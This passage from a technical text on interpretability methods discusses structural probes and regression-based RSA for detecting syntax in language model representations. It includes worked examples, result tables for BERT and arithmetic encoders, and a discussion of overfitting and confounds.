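But the probe's advantage over the raw distances was uneven. The probe tends to link words that are close together in the sentence. In simple sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, separating the subject and verb by three positions lowered its accuracy by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. For words ten levels down in a tree, it was about as accurate as the raw distances. The raw distances also matched it on the innermost subject and verb of *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*,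 perhaps because *fox* and *protects* are next to each other.

A word's predictability had little effect on accuracy, and Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe should cope with nonsensical sentences. Yet they also cite *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) as evidence that syntactic probes' performance does not carry over to sentences with invented words, in the style of *Jabberwocky*. The two results may be compatible, since an invented word is less like a language model's training text than a real word in an unlikely place.

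Researchers have also extended the method. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that one matrix recovered tree distances in every language tested, which suggests that multilingual BERT uses a shared subspace for syntax. It also reports that BERT and ELMo usually fit one scheme for drawing dependency trees better than another, so researchers still have to choose a hypothesis when they fit the distances. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) allows non-linear transformations. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds the type and direction of each link, which distances alone can't express. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' test, this version lost accuracy more slowly as subject and verb moved apart. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the original probe to trace how syntactic structure builds up across layers.

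### Reference stimuli

The structural probe compares words within a sentence. Chrupała and Alishahi wanted to compare whole sentences by their trees, and a tree kernel provides similarities between trees without giving any tree a position in space. Their *regression-based RSA* solves this by describing each stimulus through its similarity to a fixed set of reference stimuli $r_1,\dots,r_M$. Stimulus $x_i$ gets one description from the layer and another from the hypothesis:

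$$\mathbf u_i=\bigl(s_{\text{layer}}(x_i,r_1),\dots,s_{\text{layer}}(x_i,r_M)\bigr),\qquad \mathbf t_i=\bigl(s_{\text{hyp}}(x_i,r_1),\dots,s_{\text{hyp}}(x_i,r_M)\bigr)$$

A linear map with weights *W* and constants **a** then predicts the second description from the first:

$$\min_{W,\,\mathbf a}\;\sum_i\lVert W\mathbf u_i+\mathbf a-\mathbf t_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and true similarities for stimuli that the fit did not use.

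The two-feature layer shows why this can find a weak feature. Use (+, +) and (+, −) as the references, with squared distances in place of similarities:

| Stimulus, as (*a*, *b*) | Distance to (+, +) | Distance to (+, −) | First minus second | Distance to (+, +) if only *b* counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| (+, −) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| (−, +) | 36 | 40 | −4 | 0 |
| (−, −) | 40 | 36 | 4 | 1 |

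The references have the same value of *a*, so subtracting one distance from the other cancels *a*. Dividing the result by 8 and adding 1/2 gives the last column exactly. A regression can find these numbers, so *b* can score 1, compared with −0.41 in plain RSA.

With cosine similarity, the method is even closer to a probe. Once a stimulus's activation vector is scaled to length 1, its cosine with a reference is a weighted sum of the scaled activations. The map from **u** to **t** is therefore a linear probe on the rescaled representation, trained to predict how similar a tree is to each reference tree.

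Chrupała and Alishahi used 200 reference expressions for the arithmetic networks. The table gives their fitted scores, with the plain RSA score for the tree kernel in the last column.

| Encoder | Value | Depth | Tree kernel (λ = 1) | Tree kernel (λ = 0.5) | Plain RSA (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.63 | −0.33 |
| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
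| Trained on depth | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Infix-to-prefix | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

For value and depth, the fitted scores lead to the same conclusions as the ordinary probe. For the tree kernel, even the untrained encoder gets a fitted score of 0.63. This is compatible with its plain score of −0.33, because a regression can use negative weights, which make similarities that run opposite to the hypothesis as useful for prediction as those that agree with it.

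Chrupała and Alishahi therefore advise reporting the plain score too. The fitted score rises by only 0.33 from the untrained encoder to the infix-to-prefix network, while the plain score goes from clearly negative to clearly positive.

The network trained on depth has a fitted score of 0.87 but a slightly negative plain score, so the high fitted score may not mean that it represents whole trees. Depth alone may predict much of a tree's similarity to the references, since shallow trees resemble other shallow trees. Running the regression with each expression's depth as the only input would show how much.

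On English sentences, with 200 reference sentences, the fitted scores were:

| Sentence vectors | Strict matching (λ = 1) | Looser matching (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| BERT, untrained, best layer | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| BERT, trained, last layer | 0.53 | 0.59 |

With looser matching, training raises the best BERT score from 0.53 to 0.70, but word counts alone already reach 0.50. The methods differ most clearly under strict matching, where plain RSA gives only the trained networks scores above zero, while the fitted method gives every set of vectors at least 0.40. The last layer of trained BERT scores 0.53, barely higher than the best untrained layer.

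These scores are probably also slightly too high. Chrupała and Alishahi tried six penalty strengths and reported the best cross-validated score, so they used the same held-out data to choose the penalty and to evaluate the fit. With about 2,000 sentences and only six options, the effect should be small. Kaniuth and Hebart avoided this problem by choosing the penalty on a further split of the training images.

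### The price of training

Once a comparison has weights, its score depends on how many there are and what they can learn. For a layer of 1,024 units, the numbers are:

| Method | Fitted weights |
|---|---|
| Plain RSA | 0 |
| Linear probe for two classes | 1,025 |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 |
| Regression-based RSA, 200 references | 40,200 |
| Structural probe, 64 rows | 65,536 |
| Structural probe, square *B* | 1,048,576 |

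Overfitting is the most obvious danger. When there are fewer distinct words than units, a square *B* can usually match any grouping of the training words perfectly, so a fitted RSA score on the training stimuli is as uninformative as a probe's training accuracy.

Scoring on new stimuli solves this problem, provided the stimuli really are new. In running text, the same words occur in the training and test sentences, so the researcher needs a control task, just as for a probe. Kaniuth and Hebart ran a similar check by shuffling the image labels of the target matrix. Over 100 shuffles in each of four comparisons, the average fitted correlation was between −0.0003 and 0.0017, so their procedure did not produce a match when the labels were random.

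But a shuffled control can't detect a real confound, and fitting makes confounds more dangerous because the weights can amplify a faint trace of a feature such as sentence length. The fitted score of 0.50 for word counts probably reflects this amplification. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt accepts a similar limit for his own method, which can show whether a network encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the network has learned syntax.

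Fitting also makes rival hypotheses harder to compare. Kaniuth and Hebart give an example from brain research, where a simple model of face recognition is compared with a broader model of object recognition. If the researcher reweights the brain data separately for each model, the simple model may fit better because a few face-selective voxels match it well, even if the region as a whole does not. The same could happen when comparing two hypothesis matrices with a layer, since fitting would give more weight to the units that best match each matrix.

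For comparing models, Kaniuth and Hebart therefore recommend reweighting the model and leaving the brain data alone. In hypothesis-driven RSA, this means keeping the layer's distances fixed and fitting a weight for each hypothesis matrix, as in the regression that recovered the weights 9 and 1 for *a* and *b*. That regression has only one weight per hypothesis and still shows which feature dominates the layer. But it tests a different claim from a single hypothesis matrix, because it no longer predicts the strength of each feature in advance. Kaniuth and Hebart make the same point about a model of how faces are rotated in three directions. If the theory specifies how much each direction should matter, fitting the weights changes the theory being tested.
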